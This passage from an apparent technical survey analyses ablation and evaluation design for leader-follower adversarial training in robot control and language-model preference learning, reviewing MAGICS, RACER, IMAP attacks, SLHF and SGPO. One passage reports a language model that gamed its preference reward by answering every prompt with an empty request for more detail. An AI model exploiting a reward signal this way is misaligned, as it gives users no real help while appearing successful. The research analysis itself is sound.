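The small game can also test the training method. The designer starts from the exact solution and adds one complication at a time.

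| Version of the small game | Likely source of a failure that first appears here |
|---|---|
| Exact best responses | Formulation |
| Exact gradients, with a separate parameter for each state and action | Update rule or step sizes |
| Gradients from sampled episodes | Noise in the estimates |
| Neural networks for the policies and critics | Representation, or its interaction with the update rule |

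### Varying the update rule

The next experiment uses the full task. The game, the networks and the starting weights stay the same, and only the update rule changes.

Garrido-Merchán warns that the update rule can change the game that training solves, so comparing one adversary step with ten can change the game as well as the optimiser. To compare fairly, the designer should judge every final leader by its return after a new adversary has trained against it.

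The update rule also changes which states the players visit, and so how accurate their critics are. A rule may look better only because it leads to states that are easier to evaluate. To avoid this, the designer can test every rule from the same saved checkpoint by moving the leader a short distance in that rule's update direction, retraining the adversary, and measuring whether the leader's return rises. This test is too slow for routine training, but running it at a few checkpoints may be enough to reveal a rule that moves the leader in the wrong direction.

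### Varying the network

To test whether the representation causes the instability, the designer changes the critic or its features and keeps the game and the update rule fixed. The designer can replace the critic's estimates with average returns from many simulated episodes that start in the same state. If this stops the instability, the critic probably caused it. The designer can also freeze the encoder, or give the critic an input that identifies the current adversary.

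These changes can have side effects. Average returns from a few episodes are noisier than a critic's estimates, and this noise can itself cause a failure. A wider network may learn faster at the same learning rate, so each network needs its own tuning.

Martinez and colleagues tested SCORER, which treats the value network as leader and the encoder as follower, on Baird's counterexample. To control for network capacity, they used linear networks that could represent the same functions as the standard linear method, and they trained both methods on the same kind of data. The standard method diverged while SCORER converged, so extra capacity cannot explain the difference. SCORER also converged when its encoder minimised the ordinary squared error instead of the variance, so the variance objective was not essential here.

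### Crossing the factors

Changing one factor at a time can miss a problem that has two causes. Suppose a run fails if either the update rule or the critic is poor. The average returns might then be:

| | Old critic | New critic |
|---|---|---|
| Old update rule | 200 | 200 |
| New update rule | 200 | 800 |

A designer who starts from the old version and changes only one factor sees no improvement and may wrongly dismiss both changes. Training all four combinations reveals the benefit. Let $y_{ab}$ be the average return, where *a* is 1 with the new update rule and 0 with the old one, and *b* does the same for the critic. The main effect of the update rule is its average benefit across the two critics:

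$$\tfrac12\big[(y_{10}-y_{00})+(y_{11}-y_{01})\big].$$

Here it is (0 + 600)/2 = 300, and the main effect of the critic is also 300. The interaction measures how much the new critic changes the benefit of the new update rule:

$$(y_{11}-y_{01})-(y_{10}-y_{00}).$$

This is 600 − 0 = 600. If the two benefits simply added up, it would be zero.

Two versions each of the formulation, optimiser and representation give eight combinations, so ten seeds per combination would require 80 training runs. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple difference takes twice as many seeds per combination, because an interaction combines four noisy averages instead of two. If the full task is too slow to simulate, the designer can test all the combinations in the small game first.

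Returns from different formulations are comparable only if the test conditions are the same. A leader trained against a weak adversary will earn more against that adversary than another leader earns against a strong one. The designer should therefore test every leader against the same range of permitted disturbances.

### What to measure

No single number captures both training stability and robustness, so a study needs several.

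| Measure | How to calculate it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Seed variance | Variance of the final return across independent training runs | Runs that all fail in the same way |
| Drop from best return | Highest return during training minus the final return | A run that never learned anything |
| Exploitability | Return without an adversary minus the lowest return against newly trained adversaries | A policy that always earns nothing |
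| Constraint violations | Share of episodes over the cost limit, under an adversary trained to raise cost | Dangers that this adversary did not find |
| Follower's distance from its best response | Gain in the follower's objective when new or further training continues against a frozen leader | A better response that the extra training also missed |

The drop from best return should be measured under fixed test conditions, since the leader's return can fall during training just because the adversary has improved. The highest of many noisy measurements is also partly due to luck, so even a stable run will usually show a small drop. Averaging several neighbouring checkpoints reduces this error.

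Researchers can use the same new adversary to measure both exploitability and the follower's distance from its best response in a zero-sum game. In a general-sum game, they need a separate adversary for each measurement, because the follower's objective is not simply to lower the leader's return.

Many studies use five seeds, which is too few to measure variance well. If final returns follow a normal distribution and five runs have a standard deviation of 100, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true standard deviation is about 60 to 287. With 20 runs, it narrows to about 76 to 146. With five runs per method, one method's standard deviation has to be about 3.1 times the other's for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. If most runs either succeed or fail completely, the share that succeed is more informative than the standard deviation.

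### Equal tuning and computing budgets

Giving every method the same learning rate doesn't tune them equally. In the earlier two-number example with a timescale ratio of 2, the Stackelberg gradient would converge at a shared leader step size of 0.6, but descent-ascent would not. Both would converge at 0.1.

A fairer comparison tries the same number of settings for each method, chooses the best by a rule fixed in advance, and reports results on new seeds. It should also count simulated steps and computing time separately. A method that calculates second derivatives may use the same number of episodes as descent-ascent but take several times as long. Training descent-ascent for that extra time, or with larger batches, shows whether the second derivatives help more than extra computation alone.

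### RRL-Stack's comparison of algorithms

Huang and colleagues tested RRL-Stack in a highway experiment that changed the game and the update rule together, so its results cannot show the source of the improvement.

The lander experiment comes closer to separating the sources of instability because it compared Stack-PG with two versions of descent-ascent on the same regret-based game. Stack-PG trained more steadily, which is good evidence that the update rule affected stability in this game, though five seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread between runs.

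The comparison leaves some doubt about the size of the benefit. All the players used the same learning rate, which may have suited one update rule better than another. The training curves show progress per leader update, which leaves out the computation needed to estimate Stack-PG's second derivatives. The robustness tests do not measure exploitability. They were also easier than the training game, because the adversary could choose a different delay at every time step during training, while in testing the delay stayed constant throughout each episode.

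Another lander experiment kept Stack-PG and varied the follower's objective. Together, the two lander experiments show the effect of changing either the game or the update rule from a common starting point. They do not show whether Stack-PG helps more in one game than in the other, which would also require results on the same measure for descent-ascent in the zero-sum game. Neither the highway nor the lander experiments varied the network, so they do not test the representation.

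### MAGICS

In MAGICS, unlike in most of the methods covered so far, the critic leads, the robot's controller follows, and an adversary called the disturbance moves last. Wang and colleagues put the critic first because the controller and the disturbance both learn from its estimates. A change in the critic changes their policies, which then changes how accurate the critic is.

The critic's parameters are ω, and its loss *L* is the squared error of its estimates. Its Stackelberg gradient is

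$$\frac{dL}{d\omega}=\nabla_\omega L-h_1^\top H^{-1}h_2.$$

The vector $h_2$ measures how the two policies affect the critic's loss. The matrix $h_1$ measures how the critic affects the gradients that the policies follow, and $H$ contains the second derivatives of the players' objective. The correction estimates how both policies would respond to a new critic, treating the controller and the disturbance as simultaneous followers of the critic. The controller and disturbance then take ordinary gradient steps, with a higher learning rate for the disturbance.

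Wang and colleagues prove that this procedure converges if it starts close enough to a suitable equilibrium, the disturbance learns sufficiently faster than the controller, and the critic's learning rate shrinks faster than the controller's. Like the theorems behind Stack-PG, this guarantee is only local.

Wang and colleagues compared three versions. The baseline used the same learning rate for everything. The ablation gave the disturbance a higher learning rate but used an ordinary critic gradient. Full MAGICS also gave the disturbance a higher learning rate, but used the critic's Stackelberg gradient. They tested these versions with two standard algorithms: advantage actor-critic (A2C), which learns from fresh episodes, and soft actor-critic (SAC), which also reuses old data.

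One task was Half Cheetah, in which a disturbance applied extra torque to the feet of a simulated running robot. In the other, the controller had to swing a pendulum upright with more than five seconds left and then keep it within 10 degrees of vertical. The table shows how each controller performed against the disturbance from full MAGICS, with standard deviations for Half Cheetah.

| Version | Half Cheetah return, A2C | Half Cheetah return, SAC | Pendulum wins, A2C | Pendulum wins, SAC |
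|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 361 ± 155 | 990 ± 343 | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Faster disturbance | 316 ± 282 | 1,218 ± 52 | 36.4% | 51.5% |
| Full MAGICS | 972 ± 289 | 1,444 ± 143 | 78.8% | 66.5% |

On Half Cheetah, adding the critic's Stackelberg gradient raised the return by 656 with A2C and 226 with SAC. If the standard deviations describe five independent training runs, both gains are more than three times their standard errors. The faster disturbance alone changed the return by −44 with A2C and +228 with SAC, and neither change is clearly distinguishable from chance. However, the A2C results come from five sets of 100 games, and the paper doesn't make clear whether each set used a different trained policy. If not, the standard deviations are a poor measure of training stability.

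The full MAGICS controller trained with the disturbance used in this test, which may have given it an advantage. But it also had the highest Half Cheetah returns against the disturbances from the other two versions, so that advantage does not explain the result.

The evidence on stability is less favourable than the evidence on return. With A2C, full MAGICS had a larger standard deviation than the baseline, although a smaller one relative to the average return. With SAC, the faster disturbance alone had the smallest standard deviation, 52 compared with the baseline's 343, and adding the critic's gradient increased it to 143. The drop from 343 to 52 is large enough to be statistically significant if each figure covers five runs. The faster disturbance may therefore have helped stability with SAC, while the critic's gradient mainly improved return.

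The pendulum results are mixed. With A2C, the faster disturbance reduced the controller's win rate by 23 percentage points, and adding the critic's gradient raised it by 42. With SAC, full MAGICS beat the baseline by only about 5 points against the same disturbance. Against the baseline's disturbance, the version with only a faster disturbance did best, winning 83 per cent of games, compared with 80.75 per cent for full MAGICS.

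The A2C pendulum results do not support Wang and colleagues' argument that the critic's gradient also produces a stronger disturbance. The baseline controller won 59.6 per cent of games against the full MAGICS disturbance but only 53 per cent against its own. The full MAGICS controller also won more often against its own disturbance than against either of the other two, so its high win rate there may partly reflect a weak opponent.

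No version combines equal learning rates with the critic's Stackelberg gradient, so the experiments do not test whether this gradient needs a faster disturbance to work. All three versions were run with both A2C and SAC. On Half Cheetah, the gradient helped A2C by 430 more than it helped SAC, with a standard error of about 193 if there were five independent runs. But SAC also used a different approximation of the second derivatives, so the difference may not be due to the learning algorithm.

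With A2C, each Stackelberg gradient step takes about 5.5 times as much computation as an ordinary step. With SAC, the full calculation takes about 10.5 times as much, but replacing the Hessian with the Fisher matrix reduces this to 1.8 times. Wang and colleagues do not report testing the simpler versions with the extra computation, so some of the gains might disappear if all versions used the same amount.

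The source of the improvement is also uncertain. MAGICS changes the optimiser's update rule for the critic, but the critic is part of the representation, so the improvement could come from either. Measuring the critic's error against newly simulated returns would help show whether the method gave the players more accurate estimates. If it did not, the gain may have come from changing how the players' and critic's updates interact.

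Wang and colleagues also tested MAGICS on a four-legged robot while a person pulled it with a rope from different angles. They compared its policy with one from ISAACS, an earlier adversarial method, after training both with simulated forces of up to 50 newtons. The MAGICS policy kept the robot upright for the full 25 seconds under forces that peaked above 120 newtons, while the robot fell under a smaller peak force with the ISAACS policy. This is encouraging, but a person cannot apply exactly the same forces twice, and the two methods differ in several ways.

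### RACER's four versions

RACER changes both the game and the critics. Wu and colleagues penalise the adversary for pushing the robot into states that are already risky, so that the adversary does not keep causing falls that teach the robot little. They also penalise disagreement between the two critics.

If the leader's reward is $r_p$ and the risk in state *s* is *R*(*s*), the adversary's reward is

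$$r_a=-(r_p+R(s)).$$

For the walking robot, risk increases when the torso drops below a height of 1.2, when the body tilts, or when the robot moves too fast. Suppose the adversary could lower the torso from 1.2 to 0.7, and doing so would cut the leader's reward from 0.5 to 0.1. With a weight of 1 on height and no other risks, the adversary's reward would fall from −0.5 to −0.6. The adversary would therefore leave the robot standing, whereas a zero-sum adversary would push it down.

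Wu and colleagues first tested this idea on its own. They compared adversaries that became weaker in risky states, became stronger there, or ignored risk. Adversaries that became weaker in risky states led to the highest returns and the lowest variance across five seeds, while those that became stronger made training much less stable. This is evidence that the adversary's reward affects stability. However, the weights on the different risks also change during training, so the game is not completely fixed within a run.

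In their main ablation, Wu and colleagues trained QARL alone, with the risk term, with the critic penalty, and with both, which is RACER. This is the right design for measuring an interaction between the formulation and the critics. All four versions used the same base algorithm and were trained on four tasks with five seeds each.

RACER generally did best and QARL worst. Wu and colleagues report that the risk term mainly sped up early learning, while the critic penalty made training smoother. They also say that the benefits compound, because RACER's lead over the other versions grew during training. But the lead could grow even if each change's separate benefit increased over time and the two added up. Only a positive interaction, where the gain from both changes together exceeds the sum of their separate gains, would show that each change made the other more effective.

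Results for the versions with only one change are plotted as curves without numerical averages, so the tables are not enough to calculate the main effects and interaction. They do give scores for QARL and RACER against a new adversary trained on each frozen leader. The standard errors below assume five independent runs per method.

| Task | QARL | RACER | Gain | Standard error of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
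| Walker-Run | 254 ± 47 | 300 ± 47 | 46 | 29 |
| Hopper-Stand | 145 ± 196 | 190 ± 191 | 45 | 122 |
| Cheetah-Run | 293 ± 42 | 310 ± 27 | 17 | 22 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.3 ± 0.6 | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

RACER's gain equals the sum of the main effects of its two changes, the risk term and the critic penalty, but it does not show how much each contributed. For example, the 46-point gain on the walking task could come almost entirely from either change, or from an interaction between them. A separate table tests different strengths of the critic penalty, but it cannot separate the two effects. It appears to use another measure, since QARL scores 214 on the walking task there instead of 254, and the paper does not make clear whether those runs included the risk term.

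All four tasks show gains, but none of the gains is as large as twice its standard error. Both methods score close to the maximum of 500 on Cartpole-Balance, so this task could not show a large benefit. Wu and colleagues also claim that RACER has lower variance, but its standard deviation was almost the same as QARL's on the walking and hopping tasks.

The tuning was not fully equal. The other methods used the settings from QARL's experiments, while Wu and colleagues compared several strengths of the critic penalty on the same four tasks they used to evaluate RACER and chose risk thresholds for each task. Testing the chosen settings on new tasks would give a fairer estimate of the benefit.

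### The missing three-factor study

Two searches of research preprints found no study that varied the formulation, optimiser and representation together, but searches this brief could easily have missed one.

RACER's additional experiments come fairly close to separating the sources of instability. Wu and colleagues added RACER's risk term and critic penalty to RARL and to MixedNE-LD, a method that uses Langevin updates, and returns on Cheetah-Run improved in both cases. But they added the two changes together, so the results do not separate the effect of the formulation from that of the representation. In their version of MixedNE-LD, the adversary also has the same kind of actions as the leader, while in RARL it can apply different forces. The two methods therefore differ in the game as well as the optimiser.

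A complete experiment on the lander task could, for example, test every combination of two adversary rewards (zero-sum and regret-based), two update rules (descent-ascent and Stack-PG) and two critics (an ordinary one and one that receives information about the current adversary). Each of the eight combinations would need separate tuning, and every final leader would face the same newly trained adversaries.

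### Testing robustness after training

Stable training does not prove that a policy is robust. The leader may have settled on a policy that works only against its training adversary, or on one that fails consistently. In the highway task, for example, the policy that always drove to the end of the ramp had a very stable return.

Training new adversaries against the frozen leader avoids the instability of training both players together, because each adversary faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. But a new adversary can get stuck before it finds the leader's worst weakness.

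*Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) shows how much the choice of attack matters. Its attackers falsify a robot's observations within a small limit, without access to the robot's network or training rewards. An existing method, SA-RL, explores by adding random noise to the attacker's actions. The paper's own method, IMAP, adds one of four exploration bonuses, which reward the attacker for visiting many states, reaching states that earlier attackers missed, luring the robot toward a risky state, or behaving differently from earlier attackers.

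On the Hopper task, a policy trained with the WocaR defence had an average return of 3,616 without an attack and 3,633 with random noise. SA-RL reduced its return to 1,850, and the four IMAP attacks reduced it to between 1,646 and 2,917. Testing with only random noise would have missed this weakness entirely, and testing with only the weakest IMAP attack would have missed most of it.

No attack was strongest against every policy. On the Ant task, the attack that lures the robot toward a risky state was the strongest against the ATLA-SA defence, reducing the return from 5,359 to 2,611. Against the related ATLA defence, it was the weakest of the five learned attacks, leaving a return of 696, while the SA-RL attack reduced the return to zero. A robustness test should therefore use several kinds of attack and report the lowest return.

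Training several attackers of each kind from different seeds also helps. Zheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker can train many versions and use the best one, so the average attacker is not the right measure of danger. The tester should choose the strongest attacker on one set of episodes and measure it again on another, because the lowest of many noisy averages is likely to be below the true average for that attacker.

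Testing the attackers on an undefended policy can reveal basic mistakes, but success there does not prove they are strong enough. Against the undefended Hopper policy, SA-RL and all four IMAP attacks reduced the return from 3,167 to 80. Their results differed widely against the defended policies, whose weaknesses were harder to find.

Training an attacker for longer may not solve this problem if it explores badly. In a version of the Walker task that rewards the robot only for reaching a distant line, SA-RL failed to find an effective attack with 5 million samples. The IMAP attack that lures the robot toward a risky state reduced the average reward from 0.95 to −0.04 with only 500,000 samples.

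## Leader-follower training of language models

When the policy is a language model, the state is a prompt *x* and the action is a whole response *y*. The follower is given the leader's response before it writes its own. The game usually ends after each player has written one response, so no critic is needed to estimate the value of a long chain of future states. The reward comes from a preference model, which predicts the probability $p(y\succ y'\mid x)$ that people would prefer response *y* to response *y*′.

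A follower that sees the leader's actual response only needs to find the best reply to it, and that reply doesn't depend on how often the leader gives that response. This makes the follower's task simpler than that of a robot's adversary, whose best response changes whenever the leader's policy does.

Three of the four games below train the leader against an adversary. In the fourth, the leader chooses exercises for models that learn from one another. None has a cost limit, so any safety has to come from the preferences.

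### The SLHF game

*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, defines a game called SLHF between a leader π and a follower ω:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y'\mid x)\big]+\tau_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\text{ref}})-\tau_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The leader tries to write a response that the preference model will prefer to the follower's reply, and the follower tries to write a reply that wins. The two KL terms penalise each player for drifting from its starting model. For a given prompt and leader response, the follower's best policy is

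$$\omega^*(y'\mid x,y)\propto\omega_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x,y)\,\exp\!\big(p(y'\succ y\mid x)/\tau_F\big),$$

which does not depend on the leader's policy.

The standard alternative, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses human comparisons to fit one reward score per response, then trains the model to maximise that score. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) instead has two policies respond simultaneously and looks for a Nash equilibrium. The three methods differ most when preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 per cent of people rank three responses A, B, C, another 35 per cent rank them B, C, A, and 25 per cent rank them C, A, B. Then 65 per cent prefer A to B, 75 per cent prefer B to C, and 60 per cent prefer C to A.

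- With RLHF, no set of scores can reproduce the cycle, so the result depends on the data. If the data compare only A with B and B with C, the model learns to give A. If they compare only B with C and C with A, it learns to give B.
- With NLHF, the model gives A half the time, B 20 per cent of the time and C 30 per cent of the time, and wins half its comparisons against any response.
- With SLHF, the leader always gives A, which wins 40 per cent of the time against the follower's best reply, C. Giving B would win 35 per cent and giving C only 25 per cent.

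The follower is also useful after training, because a user who dislikes one answer can ask it for another. If the three groups are equally large, two samples from the NLHF policy include a given user's favourite 56 per cent of the time, and three samples 70 per cent. With SLHF, the figures are 67 and 100 per cent, because each reply moves one step around the cycle.

SLHF trains the follower to compete against the leader, but the follower can lower the leader's payoff only by writing a better answer. Users also want better answers, so SLHF deploys the follower to revise the leader's output.

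### Training one model in both roles

Training two large models would take too much memory, so the SLHF team used one model for both roles. Each training step works as follows:

1. Sample a prompt and let the model write the leader's response.
2. Show the same model the prompt, that response and an instruction to improve it, and let it write the follower's response.
3. Get the preference model's probability that the leader's response wins.
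4. Update the shared weights to raise the leader's chance of winning and the follower's, with each player's drift penalty. A factor κ multiplies the follower's part of the loss.

This is gradient descent-ascent with κ in place of the timescale ratio. κ is an imperfect substitute because an update meant for the follower also changes the leader. The AdamW optimiser also rescales the combined gradient, so raising κ may mainly slow the leader. If the two players' gradients are about the same size, the leader's share of the combined gradient is 1/2 at κ = 1, 1/6 at κ = 5 and 1/11 at κ = 10.

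The printed loss also gives the follower's drift penalty the wrong sign, which would reward the follower for moving away from its starting model. This may be a misprint, and the penalty's weight was only 0.001 in the selected runs.

### What SLHF achieved

For the main experiments, the SLHF team built a preference function from five reward models, trained on human ratings of helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The probability that one response beats another is the share of the five models that score it as better, with simpler responses counting as better for complexity and shorter ones for verbosity. The team compared 20 responses to each test prompt and found at least one preference cycle for 57 per cent of prompts.

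Starting from a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the leader's responses beat the original model's 73 per cent of the time and those of an RLHF method 61 per cent of the time. The follower's responses beat them 80 and 66 per cent of the time. The comparison with an NLHF method is less favourable at larger sizes:

| Parameters | Leader's win rate against NLHF | Follower's win rate against NLHF | Follower's win rate against leader |
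|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 50.3% | 59.4% | 60.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 37.7% | 51.1% | 68.7% |
| 3 billion | 36.2% | 49.3% | 68.8% |

At the two larger sizes, SLHF needed two responses to match one from NLHF. κ stayed at 5 for these models, and the largest leader was still improving when training stopped, so more tuning or training might narrow the gap. All these win rates come from the preference function used in training, so they measure success at the game more directly than human preference.

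The follower could also improve other models' responses. Its revisions beat the RLHF model's originals 67 per cent of the time and the NLHF model's 60 per cent of the time. When the NLHF model revised its own responses, the revisions won only 49 per cent of the time, so asking a model to improve an answer is not enough without training it to do so.

One test evaluated an 8-billion-parameter model on outside benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the responses, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 8.8 per cent before training to 35.0 for the leader and 44.6 for the follower. On IFEval, which checks explicit instructions such as word limits, accuracy rose from 67.5 to 71.7 per cent for the leader but was 61.9 per cent for the follower. The original model scored 59.9 per cent in the follower's role, so the follower's longer prompt may partly explain its lower accuracy.

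### What the follower weight shows about instability

The SLHF paper varies κ at two model sizes. Each cell gives two win rates against the starting model on validation prompts, first the leader's and then the follower's.

| κ | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.1% / 78.4% | 85.0% / 85.1% |
| 2 | not tested | 71.9% / 73.0% |
| 3 | not tested | 77.1% / 80.3% |
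| 4 | not tested | 73.6% / 80.7% |
| 5 | 72.3% / 80.6% | 72.0% / 81.8% |
| 10 | 71.0% / 78.3% | not tested |

The team suggests that the lower scores at κ = 10 show that too much weight on the follower can destabilise training. But they report only final scores, without the spread between seeds, and a leader that learned more slowly would also score lower. The experiment also does not separate κ's effect on the players' relative learning speeds from interference between the two roles, which share one network. Giving each role its own network and learning rate would help separate these effects.

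The 1.5-billion-parameter model trained at κ = 1 had the highest win rates, but the run failed because the model learned to answer every prompt with a short, empty request for more detail. Choosing a model by win rate alone would have selected this one. The optimiser had found responses that the preference function rated highly, so the fault was in the formulation.

### A game that looks for errors in preference models

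Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, use the same order of play to find comparisons that preference models get wrong. People could then label those comparisons and improve the models. Since the true preference is unknown during training, the game uses disagreement among five preference models as a substitute:

$$\min_{\pi}\max_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(x,y,y')\big],$$

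with a drift penalty for each player. Var is the variance of the five predictions. If they are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the variance is 0.08, and if they are all equal, it is zero. The leader looks for a response that the models can compare consistently with any alternative, and the follower looks for an alternative that makes them disagree. This is a genuine adversary, although its real target is the preference models.

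Another possible score is how close the average prediction is to 50 per cent. This score was slightly better at detecting errors in existing data, but the follower could maximise it by copying the leader's response. Every model would then predict exactly 50 per cent, so the variance would be zero.

In the experiments, another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the "true" preferences. Among existing response pairs, the ensemble agreed with it on 92.0 per cent of the lowest-variance tenth and 59.4 per cent of the highest-variance tenth, so variance is a useful but imperfect sign of error.

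Formenti and colleagues then set a variance threshold so that 10 per cent of comparisons from the untrained players exceeded it. After training, 33.7 per cent did. The share of comparisons that both exceeded the threshold and contained an error rose from 4.4 to 9.6 per cent.

The game looks less useful if human labels are the main expense. After training, 29.7 per cent of the high-variance comparisons contained errors, compared with about 44 per cent (4.4 out of roughly 10) for the untrained players. One could therefore find as many errors with fewer labels by generating just over twice as many comparisons with the untrained players. The trained players might still find errors that are more valuable to correct, but Formenti and colleagues did not retrain the preference models to test this.

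A follower trained against a fixed leader satisfied all the instructions in 28.3 per cent of IFEval prompts, compared with 35.1 per cent for one trained against a learning leader. This suggests that a learning leader discourages the follower from using responses that ignore the prompt to cause disagreement.

With DeepSeek as the judge, the trained leader was about as good as SLHF's, winning 50.7 per cent of comparisons, and it beat an NLHF model 54.9 per cent of the time. But it was trained for 500 optimiser steps, while the other two were trained for 63, and its training generated about 40,000 responses, ten times as many as theirs. The comparison therefore does not show that its objective is equally good.

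### The untested learning-rate ratio

Formenti and colleagues report that preliminary runs were highly sensitive to both learning rates and often became unstable. Ordinary warm-up, which starts with small learning rates and raises them, did not solve the problem. They give no failure rates or training curves for the preliminary runs.

Their solution was to warm up the ratio of the follower's learning rate to the leader's, along with the leader's rate itself. Over the first 50 of 500 steps, the leader's rate rises from 0.000001 to 0.000008 and the ratio rises from 1 to 2.5. Halfway through the warm-up, the ratio is 1.75.

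The paper does not test whether the ratio or its warm-up makes training stable. Formenti and colleagues tried three follower learning rates and three warm-up lengths but report no results for the settings they rejected. All three follower rates were higher than the leader's final rate, so the search never included equal rates. They chose the lowest follower rate and the longest warm-up, so an even lower rate or longer warm-up might have worked better.

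Their convergence theorem does not settle the question either. It covers an exact version of the game with finite sets of prompts and responses, and it assumes that the follower learns faster. In this version, the follower's best reply does not depend on the leader's policy, so the follower approaches it at a steady rate whatever the leader does. As the follower gets closer, the error in the leader's updates shrinks to zero. The same argument proves convergence when the follower learns at the same rate as the leader, or even more slowly, as long as neither player's steps are too large.

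The instability must therefore come from something the exact version leaves out. One possible cause is that a language-model follower trains only on responses the leader gives, whereas the exact algorithm updates the follower's reply to every possible response. If the leader moves to an unfamiliar response, the follower may reply badly at first, making that response look better than it is. Noisy gradients are another possible cause. Three kinds of run would help separate these explanations: runs with equal rates, runs with a fixed ratio of 2.5, and runs in which the follower also trains on older leader responses.

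### SGPO: shifting the preference gaps

*Stackelberg Self-Annotation* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2025) uses an adversary that writes no responses. Its framework, SGPO, builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. For each pair, the gap ξ measures how much the log-probability of the preferred response has risen during training, minus the rise for the rejected response. DPO maximises the average of log σ(ξ), where σ converts the gap into a probability.

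SGPO lets the adversary replace the policy's gap distribution $\hat\alpha_\pi$ with another distribution α within a fixed distance ε:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\alpha:\,W_1(\alpha,\hat\alpha_\pi)\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\alpha}\big[\log\sigma(\xi)\big].$$

The Wasserstein distance $W_1$ is the smallest average distance the gaps must move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose two pairs have gaps of 2 and 0, and ε is 0.1. If the adversary uses its whole budget on one pair, it can lower that gap by 0.2. Lowering the gap of 0 reduces log σ by 0.105, while lowering the gap of 2 reduces it by 0.026. The adversary therefore does more damage by attacking the pair that the policy barely distinguishes.

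If the gaps can take any value, the adversary can do slightly better by moving a tiny fraction of the distribution extremely far. Chu and colleagues cite a result that the worst case is then exactly the ordinary average minus ε. Because ε is the same for every policy, the best SGPO policy is also the best DPO policy. SGPO therefore has no theoretical advantage over DPO in this case, despite the paper's claim of lower regret. Any difference must come from the practical version, which limits the range of the gaps and approximates the loss with *K* straight lines.

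The practical version, SSAPO, starts with 2,000 human-labelled pairs. In each of three rounds, the model ranks its own responses to new prompts, a solver calculates the worst-case gaps, and the model trains on the reweighted pairs. The adversary has no network or learning rate, so there is no timescale ratio to tune.

With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, SSAPO reached a length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate of 24.4 per cent, compared with 9.0 per cent for DPO trained on the human-labelled pairs alone. SSAPO still reached 19.8 per cent with ε = 0, which removes the adversary, so most of the gain came from the additional self-labelled data.

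The win rate was 22.9 per cent with five lines, 23.2 with six and 19.1 with seven. The drop may point to instability, because more lines approximate the loss more accurately. Chu and colleagues attribute it to the solver, but they changed only the number of lines and cannot rule out chance. Other results suggest that chance could matter. The Mistral model's win rate was 26.9 per cent in a separate test without added label noise, and reversing a quarter of the human labels raised the Llama model's win rate from 33.3 to 43.7 per cent. Chu and colleagues interpret the increase as regularisation, but showing that would require repeated runs with different seeds. They also caution that their method addresses errors in training labels and does not replace defences against malicious prompts.

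### A leader without an adversary

In *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the leader is a simple algorithm that selects instructions, and the followers are a pool of language models. Two models answer each instruction, the others judge the answers, and the models train on the results. The leader's reward is higher for instructions that are difficult but answerable and that produce a suitable gap between the two answers' scores. This resembles PAIRED's search for difficult but solvable environments.

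The two answering models compete with each other, but neither tries to lower the leader's reward, so this is a training curriculum and provides no worst-case protection. The leader gives more weight to instructions that have recently been useful, without predicting how the models will respond to its choices. Its algorithm's standard guarantee compares the leader's total reward with that of the best single instruction in hindsight, and does not ensure that the algorithm reaches a Stackelberg equilibrium.
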